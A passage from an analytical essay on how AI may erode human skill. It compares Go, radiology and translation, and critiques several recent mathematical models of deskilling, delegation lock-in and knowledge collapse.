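Here g is growth before AI, a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge. The number θ measures how widely experts differ in skill, and T is the length of each half of a career. Ide sets g at 2%, x at 65%, θ at 0.5 and T at 20 years.

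If AI automates 5% of entry-level tasks, annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points, and if it automates 30%, by about 0.35 points. Ide combines the larger loss with a forecast that AI will bring a one-time productivity gain of 7%. Slower growth would cancel that gain within 20 years, and by 2100 output would be about 14% lower than without AI. In the milder case, slower growth would cancel a one-time gain of 0.71% within 15 years, and output would end up 2.7% lower.

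Ide presents these numbers as rough illustrations and leaves out any boost that AI gives to innovation, which could easily exceed these losses. The numbers also depend heavily on x, because the formula squares x when θ is 0.5. Halving x to 32.5% reduces the larger loss from 0.35 points to about 0.08. Finally, Ide assumes that every entry-level task teaches something, but newcomers would learn no less if AI took over only drudgery that teaches nothing.

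In a revised version of the paper, Ide shows that growth can suffer even if every novice still finds a job. When the best experts automate, they take on fewer novices, and the others have to learn from weaker experts. Ide cites Oyer's finding that economists who graduated in a poor job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were still publishing less years later.

The revised version also describes how AI could improve training. If AI saves senior people enough time, they can run more projects and take on more juniors. Spreadsheets replaced clerks' arithmetic but also created junior work, such as cleaning data and checking complicated formulas. Ide thinks the early evidence points more towards AI replacing juniors, and cites a study in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% compared with other firms, while senior employment held steady.

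### Reviewing code instead of writing it

All this matters less if writing code is becoming obsolete. On this view, the skill is changing from writing programs to specifying what they should do and reviewing what AI produces. The developer Willison (2026) calls the Bun translation "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", meaning the skilled direction of AI agents, and praises its trial runs and adversarial review. Programmers have made a similar change before. Few now write processor instructions directly, because compilers produce them from code that is easier to read.

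AI is only partly comparable to a compiler. Programmers rarely have to check a compiler's work, because it follows fixed rules and almost always translates code correctly. AI can misinterpret a vague request, so someone must judge whether its code does what was intended. It is unclear whether newcomers can learn to judge code that they could not have written.

Sumner learned by writing Bun. It began in 2021 as a line-by-line translation, by hand, of part of another program, and AI later did much the same job for the whole of Bun. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created the language that Bun has now abandoned, remembers Sumner rushing into problems before he had the skill to solve them. The engineering was often mediocre, but Kelley calls this the best way to learn. One developer's history can't prove that others need the same training, but because Sumner had it,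 the Bun translation isn't evidence that they can do without it.

Shen and Tamkin's results allow either answer. The two people who let AI write the code and then questioned it had the best scores, which suggests that careful reviewing can teach a lot. But finding faults is the skill a reviewer needs most, and it was the one where people with AI fell furthest behind those without it.

A convincing test would follow beginners for several years. Researchers would randomly assign some to write code by hand at first and others to specify and review AI's code from the start, with equally good mentors for both groups. Both groups would then work without AI to find, explain and repair hidden faults in unfamiliar programs, including kinds of fault that AI reviewers tend to miss. Researchers would also check who noticed when a program ran perfectly but did the wrong thing. If the group that started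 with AI did as well as the group that started by hand, and as well as developers who trained before AI, the profession could give up writing code by hand. The test would have to start soon, because it needs experienced mentors and a comparison group who can still write code unaided.

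## Go, radiology and translation: three fields that AI changed in different ways

A profession does not always shrink when AI can do its work, though employers may be hiring fewer junior programmers for that reason. Programs have beaten the best players of the board game Go since 2016, but people still play it for a living. American hospitals are short of radiologists, ten years after a famous prediction that AI would soon outperform them. Translators have done worse, although the software that first reduced demand for their work was far less capable than the Go programs.

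### Who still plays Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the grid than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and professional chess continued afterward.

The number of Go players in Japan has fallen steeply, but AI is not an obvious cause. The Nihon Ki-in (2025), Japan's Go association, published government survey figures for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which programs also beat the best humans.

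| Year | People who played Go | People who played shogi |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2,046,000 | 4,416,000 |
| 2011 | 1,528,000 | 3,929,000 |
| 2016 | 1,401,000 | 3,633,000 |
| 2021 | 1,046,000 | 3,370,000 |

Go lost about 25% of its players between 2006 and 2011, when no program could beat a top professional, and about 25% again between 2016 and 2021. Shogi lost only 7% in the later period. AI may have put some people off Go, but the game had lost players just as fast without it, and the last survey came during the pandemic, which kept people away from clubs. AlphaGo may even have attracted some players. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of game-playing AI, reports that publicity about AlphaGo's matches created much new interest in Go, but gives no numbers.

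The number of professionals has held up better than the number of amateurs. The Nihon Ki-in paid 426 professionals in the 2023 financial year, and that number has been rising since the 1980s, although it includes retired players. But these payments now take up more than half of the association's income, up from 29% in the 1980s. The association has run at a loss in most of the past 30 years and wants to spend less on players. A shrinking audience may therefore threaten Japan's professionals more than stronger AI does.

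People can still make a living from Go because tournament sponsors pay for a contest between two people, whereas a company that needs a contract in French may not care who translated it. Tournaments bring in about 60% of the Nihon Ki-in's income. According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), unusual play delights fans but has become rarer now that players memorise the openings AI recommends. The former world number one Ke Jie said in 2021 that watching the same openings again and again was tiring and painful.

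Tournaments also protect unaided skill, because players may not consult a program during the game. Each result tests what a person can do alone, and hospitals and software firms seldom have such a test. Online games are a less reliable test. In the comments on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a LessWrong essay, its author says that Go servers rarely punish cheating, while chess websites look for it automatically and act on what they find.

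### Better moves, and more of the same ones

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. If the program's move would have given a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player lost three percentage points. They also recorded which moves nobody had made before.

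Professional Go players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played new moves more often, and those moves were more often good. Memorising the program's choices would explain part of the improvement, but moves that differed from those choices got better too. *PGD* (2022), which describes a separate collection of professional games, also found that players gave away less of their chance of winning after AlphaGo.

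The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, when players can still rely on preparation. A commenter on the LessWrong essay argues that players have improved only in this phase, and not in the decisive later part. Shin and colleagues cannot test this claim with their data. They also cannot establish what caused the improvement, because they compared periods and had no group of professionals without access to AI. A program graded the moves, so players who imitate programs will tend to score well, but these programs are so much stronger than people that agreeing with them usually means playing better.

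*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the later part of the game. It measures how strongly a move in one unsettled area of the board affects the prospects in others. Professionals since 2016 have kept more of these connected fights open than earlier professionals did, including in the middle of the game. That doesn't prove they play better, and people still make more errors as the fights accumulate. The rise also began after 2008, when programs were improving but still well below the top professionals, so AlphaGo cannot have started it.

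The improvement came with a loss of variety. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied standard patterns, the eight-move sequences that players typically use to open a corner of the board. For 15 years the four most popular patterns made up 8% to 13% of those played. After the first strong program became publicly available in February 2017, their share rose to as much as 37%. A common measure of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. That is equivalent to professionals going from about 200 equally popular patterns to about 20.

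This is compatible with the finding that players made more new moves, because many players adopted the same new moves. The best players converged the most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 67% of those used by the top tenth of players and 53% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that AI recommends a move without explaining it, and that only very strong players can work out what to do next.

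*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found a much smaller effect. In 118,348 games played since 1600, AI caused only a modest, short-lived disturbance in opening moves. However, Beheim looked at the first two moves, which leave less room for change than a sequence of eight. He also found that variety had declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones, and that it was greatest when the number of players was intermediate. Similarly, groups in the virtual totem pole experiment explored more when they were only partly connected.

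AI has mostly been good for the survival of skill at Go. Professionals still play unaided, and they play better than before, at least in the opening. AI has also given good training to people who lacked it. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, AI has greatly helped women, who had long been underdogs in the game. But if everyone learns from similar programs, the profession may have few independent ideas even if it has many players.

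### Radiologists, ten years after Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He expected AI to outperform them within five years, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). AI did outperform radiologists in some tests. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a free model from 2017 that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology.

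Hospitals kept training and hiring radiologists. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, quotes Mousa's figure of 1,208 American training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a record and 4% more than the year before. Average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article.

The figures for 2026 look similar. Synthesis Health, which sells radiology software, counts 1,241 training places. The share that hospitals filled fell from 98.4% to 97.6%, and the company reports that students are slightly less interested in the field. Even so, a rough calculation from these numbers suggests that about 20 more people took up a place than in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that employers were advertising about 4,333 radiologist jobs in March and took 130 days on average to fill one. Citing a different survey, it puts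 average pay in 2025 at $571,000, up 9% in a year.

Some reports of shortages concern workers other than radiologists. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, write that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. Technologists operate the scanners, so a program that interprets images does not replace them.

Vacancies can also reflect a lack of supply. The Radiological Society of North America's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* attributes the shortage to early retirement and flat funding for training places as well as the growing number of scans. So AI may have reduced how many radiologists hospitals need, but any reduction has been too small to offset everything adding to the shortage.

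### Why hospitals still need them

Demand for scans grew because Americans were getting older and more of them had health insurance, as Fortune points out. Faster work can also increase demand. When a scan becomes cheaper or quicker, doctors may order one for a patient they would previously have sent home. Mousa compares AI with the switch from film to digital images, which let radiologists read more quickly. Doctors then ordered many more scans.

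Many of the models were also less useful in hospitals than in tests. According to Slashdot's summary, they can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at a hospital other than the one whose images they were trained on, and only 48% of radiologists use AI. Mousa also found malpractice policies that cover a diagnosis only if a doctor has reviewed it, so a hospital with such a policy would not be covered if it let software report on its own.

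Finally, radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest talking to patients and other doctors, teaching, and doing administrative work. If AI did half of the interpretation, each scan would take 18% less of a radiologist's time, and the same staff could handle about 22% more scans. If AI did all of it, they could handle about 56% more. These rough estimates assume that the other work grows in step with the number of scans, which is probably about right for talking to patients but overstates the growth in teaching. Growth in scanning could absorb the 22% gain fairly easily without job cuts, but could absorb the 56% gain only over a longer period.

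In the second case, hospitals could employ as many radiologists as they do now even if none of them interpreted images without AI. As with endoscopists, the number of jobs is a poor measure of unaided skill.

More capable AI systems are starting to do some of radiologists' interpreting, whereas earlier inventions such as CT gave them more to interpret. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* describes radiologists using AI to decide which scans are urgent, sharpen images and summarise reports, none of which replaces their judgement. But Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, writes that some systems now produce a preliminary interpretation or suggest a diagnosis.

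So far this has hardly affected the number of radiologists. The small drop in the share of places filled could be an early sign that students expect less work, or just ordinary variation. A doctor who starts training in 2026 will not be fully qualified for several years, so students must guess what the job will be like by then. If many of them took Hinton's view, they could cause a shortage of radiologists whether or not AI could replace any.

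### Translators

Translators faced competition from weaker software long before chatbots, when Google released its Translate app in 2010. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, found that translator employment declined in the parts of the United States where more people adopted the app. In the academic version, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets. Places where people use the app a lot may differ in other ways, so the researchers also tried to isolate differences in use that were unrelated to local demand for translators. This statistical method, called instrumental variables, gave the same result.

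The effect on translators was gradual. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports an estimate that slightly higher use of Google Translate was associated with 0.71% lower growth in translators' jobs, which added up to about 28,000 fewer positions. Most of these positions were never created, rather than lost to layoffs. The Financial Times column *How AI has de-skilled translation* finds the same pattern in national figures. The number of translators and interpreters almost stopped growing around 2010, and their pay began to fall behind the average. The number has dropped since the newer AI systems arrived.

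About 6.87 million people work in translation in China, 0.9% more than a year earlier, according to Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing (Southern Metropolis Daily, 2026). The industry's output fell in 2025, although the official figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. Peng says machines alone now do almost 30% of translation tasks, and people correct a machine's draft in another 40%. That leaves about 30% in which a person might translate from the start. In some way, 99.1% of professionals use AI. Many of the 6.87 million may no longer translate unaided often enough to count as practitioners.

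Beginners have suffered most, according to four Chinese translators interviewed for Huxiu's *年轻译员的窄路* ("The narrow road of young translators", 2026). Newcomers used to gain experience on cheap, simple jobs. AI now does most of these, and the clients who still pay for a person want years of experience, which newcomers have no way to get. Agencies offer them machine drafts to correct, sometimes for 30 or 40 yuan (about five dollars) per thousand characters. Ordinary rates are 150 to 200 yuan, while good work brought 350 to 500 in 2017.

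Four interviewees are too few to represent millions of people, and AI was not their only problem. The pandemic had already halved the income of one of them, Anna, who runs a translation company. Business did not recover in 2023, when foreign firms were also cutting back in China. Anna has since specialised in medical translation and earns almost as much as before the pandemic. Her experience fits the rest of the account because she had built up her skills before the cheap work disappeared.

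The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the world's best-known schools for translators and interpreters, announced in 2025 that it would end its in-person graduate courses in summer 2027. Many commentators blamed AI, according to the Southern Metropolis Daily, but the closure of one expensive private school is weak evidence for that. Whatever the cause, the loss matters because learning to interpret at conferences takes long practice with teachers who can do it.

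### Fewer translators, or fewer people who know both languages?

A country can lose translators without losing people who know two languages. Another of the four Chinese translators has left the profession and now works on compliance at a drug company. She uses her English there when foreigners are involved and translates on the side, so she could still tell whether a translation is accurate. Millions of other people know a second language from their families or from living abroad, which doesn't depend on translators' pay.

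Anyone who knows both languages can catch many translation errors, such as a missing "not" in a contract. Interpreting a speech while the speaker is still talking, or translating a surgical manual, takes further skills that professional interpreters and translators have. Those skills could decline with the profession, even in a country full of bilingual people.

Machine translation may in time also reduce the number of bilingual people. Frey and Llanos-Paredes found that it had lowered employers' demand for foreign language skills in general, not only for translators. Students who learn a language mainly for their career would therefore have less reason to start. But people also learn languages for other reasons, and lower demand from employers does not show that fewer people speak a foreign language.

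The risk is greatest for language pairs that few people know. Peng says AI is still poor at languages with little written material to train on. Those languages also tend to have few translators, and a small group that loses its beginners runs out of teachers sooner.

### Four conditions

Four other conditions explain these differences better than the quality of the machines does. Professional players stayed in Go after programs surpassed people completely, while translators lost work to Google Translate even though it made obvious mistakes.

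| | Go | Radiology | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for people when machine work is cheap | Steady, because spectators want human players | Growing so far, with more scans | Falling for ordinary texts |
| Duty to use a person | Tournament rules | Licensing, liability and insurance | Little, outside courts and some official documents |
| Pleasure or status in the practice | High, and most players are amateurs | High status and pay | Pleasure for many, but falling pay |
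| Whether beginners are paid to learn | Seldom, before or after AI | Yes, in hospital training posts | Less and less |

Cheap machine work helps a profession only if it increases demand for the work its members still do. Radiologists get more patients when scans become cheaper. People surely translate more text when translation becomes cheaper, but software can supply most of it without a translator. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not whole jobs. That describes radiology better than translation, where one task made up most of the job.

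A rule requiring human involvement keeps people employed, but does not necessarily keep them skilled. If a radiologist had to sign every report, they could comply by signing whatever the software had written. Go tournament rules are stricter because they require the player to do the work. Custom can have a similar effect to law. Peng says no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation, though publishers could drop that standard if readers stopped noticing the difference.

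People can keep a skill alive because they enjoy it, even if nobody pays for it. More than a million Japanese people still play Go for fun, and people also learn languages for pleasure. Nobody reads chest X-rays for pleasure, so radiology depends entirely on hospitals paying for it.

The last condition probably matters most for the next generation. Go players mostly learn at their own or their parents' expense, so AI took no paid work from beginners. Hospitals pay trainee radiologists from training funds, so a trainee doesn't have to be cheaper than a machine to keep the post. Beginners in translation had to fund their training with simple paid work, as many junior programmers do, so they were vulnerable once software could do that work for less.

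Three fields are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since radiology has nearly all of them in its favour and translation almost none. Some of these conditions could also change quickly. If insurers began to cover reports that no doctor had read, hospitals could save money by letting software handle the simplest scans. Trainees learn on those scans, so radiology could then begin to lose beginners, as translation has.

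## Models that add AI to the loss of skill

Professions have used capable AI for only a few years, which is too short to show what happens to a skill over several generations of learners. In 2026, several groups of researchers tried to work this out with mathematical models. Such models can show the conditions under which a skill would be lost, but they can't prove that it will be. In one model, AI changes what each generation learns from the last. The others describe a feedback loop in which people who rely on AI lose skill or stop learning, which gives them more reason to rely on it.

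### AI in Henrich's model

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, by Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, extends Henrich's model by assuming that AI lowers both the transmission loss, α, and the spread in learners' results, β. In the model, learners who use AI make fewer mistakes, but their results are more alike, as they are in experiments on writing and brainstorming with AI.

In the main simulation, complement use (AI only for advice) cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitute use (AI for most of the work) halves both. People occasionally compare themselves with someone else and tend to adopt that person's way of using AI if the person is doing better. Substitute use prevails because its users do better on average in each generation.

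However, a group's progress depends on its best members, and substitute use produces fewer outstanding results. Zhong and colleagues simulated two populations of 1,000 people. In each, 10% of people used AI at first, as a complement in one population and as a substitute in the other, and their way of using it then spread. The population with substitute use was ahead at first, but the one with complement use overtook it after 18 generations.

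The 18 generations are rounds of learning, not human lifetimes. The delay depends on how quickly AI use spreads. If everyone used AI from the start, Henrich's formula puts those who use it as a complement ahead by the second round.

Using AI as a complement prevailed over using it as a substitute only when people mostly copied others in their own group. In one simulation, it was enough for 85% of encounters to be within the group, while another required more than 90%. Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend preserving boundaries between organisations. This could make hard skills more difficult to maintain, because people in the simulation also learn the skill itself only within their group. Dividing 1,000 people into three groups leaves each with an effective population of about 333.

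### What AI does to the critical population size

AI lowers the critical population size, N*, if it reduces α by a larger percentage than β, and raises N* if it reduces β by more. The table applies this to a skill whose ratio of α to β is 7.5, which 1,000 learners can almost sustain without AI. The last column gives the change in average skill per generation for 4,000 learners, in units of the original β.

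| Effect of AI | Ratio α/β | N* | Change with 4,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.5 | about 1,015 | +1.37 |
| α down 20%, β down 5% | 6.3 | about 311 | +2.43 |
| Both down 50% | 7.5 | about 1,015 | +0.69 |
| α down 30%, β down 50% | 10.5 | about 20,400 | −0.81 |
| α down 20%, β down 50% | 12 | about 91,400 | −1.56 |

Complement use, as the main simulation defines it, lets a much smaller group keep the skill. Substitute use leaves the minimum group size, N*, unchanged but halves the speed at which the skill improves or declines. If AI reduces the spread by much more than the transmission loss, the skill starts to decline in a group of 4,000 where it had been improving.

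The last row also represents complement use, with values from a different simulation by Zhong and colleagues. Depending on which of their values is right, using AI only for advice could cut N* by two-thirds or multiply it by 90. They chose these values to show how the model behaves and did not measure them in any profession.

None of the paper's simulations tests the loss of a skill. All of them use an α of 1 and a β of 0.5, a ratio of 2, which gives an N* of about four people. A population of 1,000 is therefore in no danger, and skill keeps growing with either kind of use. In the simulations, the "cultural collapse" that the paper warns about is a slowdown in that growth.

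A deeper problem is that the model measures people's skill in AI-assisted work. If AI helps a beginner write a good contract, the beginner's α falls, even if they couldn't have written it alone. The model can therefore show assisted work improving for generations even as unaided skill disappears.

Bastani's trial of an unrestricted assistant suggests that AI could well raise α for unaided skill. Suppose that learners who rely on AI fall 10% further short of the expert when they work alone, and that β stays the same. Then α/β rises from 7.5 to 8.25, and N* more than doubles, from about 1,015 to about 2,150.

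That 10% would matter more than losing a fifth of the learners. It reduces the gain in each generation by 0.75β, while losing the learners reduces it by 0.22β. If Henrich's model is roughly right, a profession that tracks only how many juniors it hires could miss the greater danger that each of them learns a little less.

### A collapse at 85% of human capability?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make the most dramatic claim. They report that human capability collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of it. They describe people's capability, H, and the share of work they delegate to AI, D, with two equations:

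dH/dt = a(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − fHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

H, D and K, which is AI's capability, all run from 0 to 1. In the first equation, people learn at a rate a from the work they still do, and forget at a rate f as they delegate. (The letters a and f replace the paper's α and β, which mean something else in Henrich's model.) People learn faster if they already have some capability, and the 0.01 lets them relearn slowly from nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are, and when others delegate.

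Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who started with a capability of 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their work to AI. The people's capability stayed above 0.80 when the AI's capability was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when the AI's was 0.85, at 0.16 when the AI's was 0.90, and at 0.05 when the AI's was 0.95.

The threshold of 0.85 depends on random variation in the simulation as well as on the equations. Under the equations alone, fully capable people who delegate nothing stay that way until AI's capability reaches 1. In the simulation, random variation pushes some people into dependence earlier. The starting level of 0.8 probably matters too, because people delegate more readily once AI is better than they are. Park and colleagues report that different starting levels can lead to different outcomes even when all other settings are the same.

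Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible contains an error. They estimate that people who had lost all capability would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to regain half of it. This estimate assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, but in their equation people learn faster as they improve. Solving the equation with the same values gives about 92 steps, which is roughly how long it would take for the capability of people who delegate everything to fall from 0.8 to 0.05. The equations do support the weaker claim that people who have become dependent will not recover by themselves while AI remains available.

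The evidence for the model is also thin. Park and colleagues took one result from each of four fields and chose the rate of forgetting that reproduced it. A curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point, so these fits cannot show that the model is right. For example, they calculated a loss of 2% a week from the fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists. At that pace, doctors would lose about two-thirds of their detection rate in a year, but the Japanese endoscopists who worked with AI for three years showed no decline. Park and colleagues also treat a task that 38% of pilots failed as a 38% loss of capability, which assumes that nearly all the pilots could once do it.

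Park and colleagues mainly test their model on the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, an international school assessment, from 2003 to 2022. They use internet use as a proxy for delegation, and the model accounts for about 95% of the variation among 102 scores. But using the internet is not the same as delegating mathematics, and all the scores date from before students had capable chatbots. Park and colleagues acknowledge that many other things changed as internet use grew. Scores also differ much more between countries than within one country over time, so a model that starts each country near its own first score would account for most of the variation. Even a perfect fit to a gradual decline would not show a cliff at 0.85.

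They estimate AI's current ability by dividing its scores on four tests by those of human experts and averaging the results. This puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 0.86 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in 2025, both past the threshold. But a multiple-choice test in medicine is a poor measure of how well AI can do a doctor's job, and the result depends on which tests are chosen.

Go is a counterexample to any general threshold, since professionals have kept their skill even though programs far surpass them. The equations don't account for tournament rules that prevent players from delegating to programs. Park and colleagues rightly call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from their model, not an established fact.

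### Why a group might not return from AI

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) gives a better-founded account of lock-in. It models when people who rely on AI would go back to working without it. A fully skilled person working without AI produces work worth 1, and AI-assisted work is worth b, whoever does it. People gain skill when they work without AI and lose it when they use AI. From time to time, each person looks at someone else's choice and is more likely to copy it if it produces more valuable work.

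A group of experts takes up AI only if b is greater than 1, which means that AI-assisted work is worth more than their own. If nobody lost skill, the group would give AI up as soon as b fell below 1. But once everyone has lost the skill, the group gives AI up only after b falls much further, to 0.32 in the main example.

Imagine that everyone in the group uses AI and one person tries to work without it. At first this person can do almost nothing and has to relearn. Meanwhile nearly everyone this person meets uses AI, so there is constant temptation to go back. The group returns to unaided work only if such people, on average, persuade more than one other person each before they give up. Lambiotte shows that this happens only if their average skill during the attempt is worth more than AI-assisted work. If r is the rate of relearning and q the rate at which people give up, that average is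 roughly

r / (r + q)

Suppose people reconsider their choice about once a week. In the main example, they relearn at a rate of 0.2 a week and give up at about 0.5 a week, so a typical attempt lasts two weeks. The formula gives a threshold of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The exact threshold is slightly higher, at 0.32, because people who have regained more skill are less likely to give up. If relearning is twice as fast, the formula gives 0.44 and the exact threshold is 0.49. People would then return once AI-assisted work was worth less than about half as much as an expert's, instead of a third.

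How fast people lose skill does not affect this threshold, because someone who has lost all their skill cannot lose any more. But it does affect how easily a group becomes dependent. When b is 0.6, a group may or may not become fully reliant on AI. With slow loss, it moves towards full reliance once about 71% of its members use AI, and that share falls to 48% when loss is four times as fast. These figures apply to groups whose skills have had time to adjust.

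Who has the skill also matters. Lambiotte simulated groups in which 70% of people used AI and average skill was 0.6. Some groups returned to unaided work and others ended up relying on AI completely, so an employer who knew only the average skill of the staff could not predict the outcome. Skill held by people working without AI did about three times as much to help a group return to unaided work as the same amount held by AI users, whose skill was fading.

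A temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can have a permanent effect. In one set of simulations, Lambiotte temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2. If people reconsidered weekly, all the groups went back to unaided work after a 15-week advantage, but after 17 weeks every group had passed a tipping point and none went back.

The model is not calibrated to any data, so neither 0.32 nor 17 weeks is a forecast for a real profession. It also assumes that AI helps everyone equally. When Lambiotte let skilled people get more out of AI, the range in which a group could become locked in shrank from 0.24 to as little as 0.05.

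A more worrying simplification is that people can relearn everything by practising alone. That may be realistic for someone who is just out of practice, but it is wrong for skills that depend on tacit knowledge, as the attempt to remake Fogbank showed. If people need a teacher to relearn, and no good teacher is left, the return threshold could be far lower than 0.32.

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, reached similar conclusions independently. They also assume that AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI, because it becomes less original. In their main example, AI use jumps once its basic benefit reaches about 0.93 of the value of expert work, and drops back only when the benefit falls to about 0.33. (The likeness to Lambiotte's 0.32 is a coincidence, since the two examples use different assumptions.)

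This loss of originality makes AI less attractive when everyone uses it, which limits its spread. So making AI's output more varied, which would reduce the sameness, could also make widespread reliance harder to reverse. Frigerio and colleagues also find that if people seldom change how they work, a population can divide into people who depend on AI and highly skilled people who work without it. This division might help the skill survive, because it leaves some practitioners to learn from.

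The same feedback can trap a single learner. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who delegates more whenever AI's recent results are better than the learner's own. Such a learner ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything. Under the paper's standard settings, when the learner and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, the dividing line between these outcomes is delegating a third of the work. When both have a skill of 0.8, it is only a ninth. Better AI therefore makes it easier to end up unskilled, and makes delegating look good for longer. If the learner instead always delegates half of the work, skill settles at about a third of its maximum, whatever its starting level. The tipping point therefore comes from adjusting reliance to short-term results. The model has not been calibrated, and its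 learners never think ahead, as a trainee worried about an examination might.

### Accurate advice and shared knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) examine how AI could reduce shared knowledge even if every user benefits from its advice. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. A person who makes the effort to learn about a case also adds a little to the general knowledge that others can use.

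Economists call this benefit to others an externality, and people tend to ignore it when deciding how much effort to make. Suppose that an hour spent investigating an unusual case costs a doctor $30 and improves the doctor's own decisions by $50. It also teaches something worth $1 to each of 1,000 colleagues. The doctor does the work because $50 is more than $30. If AI then gives such good advice that the hour improves the doctor's decisions by only $10, the doctor stops. Stopping leaves the doctor $20 better off, but the colleagues together lose learning worth $1,000.

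Shared knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how it changes from one period to the next as

1/X′ = 1/(X + gIe) + Σ²

where X is the accuracy of general knowledge now and X′ its accuracy in the next period. Each of I people who pool their findings makes an effort e, and g is how much that effort adds. Σ² is how quickly the world changes. Without any effort, X shrinks in every period.

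The tipping point arises because general knowledge also makes effort worthwhile. For example, a doctor who understands a disease gains more from examining the patient closely. If general knowledge falls, people make less effort, which reduces knowledge further. In the model, this can end in a complete collapse if a 1% drop in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4%. In that case, a community whose general knowledge falls below a critical level will eventually lose all of it. More accurate AI raises this level, and beyond a certain accuracy, a community will lose its general knowledge no matter how much it started with.

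If effort is less sensitive, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge but does not cause a collapse. The MIT Stone Center's research summary *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives professions with mandatory training as an example.

Pooling knowledge among more people helps because each person's effort reaches more colleagues and the larger stock of knowledge gives everyone more reason to make an effort. But for very large communities, the accuracy of AI that a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share their findings. If a 1% drop in reward reduces effort by 5%, tolerating one more unit of accuracy, as the model measures it, requires about 12 times as many people. Better sharing therefore can't keep pace with AI that improves quickly.

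Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people are best off with moderately accurate AI, and that a regulator could improve welfare by making its advice less precise. This conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that advice about a particular case is useless without general knowledge. This seems too strong, because a patient can benefit from the right drug even if nobody nearby understands why it works. The second is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When they drop this assumption, knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. They accept that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the answer, as in formal proofs.

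Their evidence that something like this is already happening comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Activity there has fallen since people began asking AI instead. This suggests that people are sharing less in public, but many of the missing questions may have been routine and would have taught nobody anything new.

### People, evidence and N*

The models differ in how much the number of people matters, and none of them has passed a real test of its main prediction.

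| Model | Does the number of people matter? | Tipping point | Comparison with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Yes, as in Henrich's model | None | None |
| Park and colleagues | Not examined | Yes | Fitted to existing results, which do not test the threshold |
| Lambiotte | Hardly | Yes | None |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Not in the main theory, which assumes a very large population | Yes | None |
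| Huang and Vishnoi | No, there is one learner | Yes | None |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Yes, the number who pool knowledge | Yes, if effort is very sensitive to its reward | None |

In Lambiotte's simulations, the dividing line between return and full reliance barely moved when the population grew from 5,000 to 50,000. If the feedback between skill and reliance is the main danger, a large profession is no safer than a small one, whereas in Henrich's model it is much safer. The results differ because the people in Lambiotte's simulations copy each other's decision to use AI but never learn the skill from each other. People in a real profession do both, and no model here combines the loss of skill through disuse with learning from the best practitioner.

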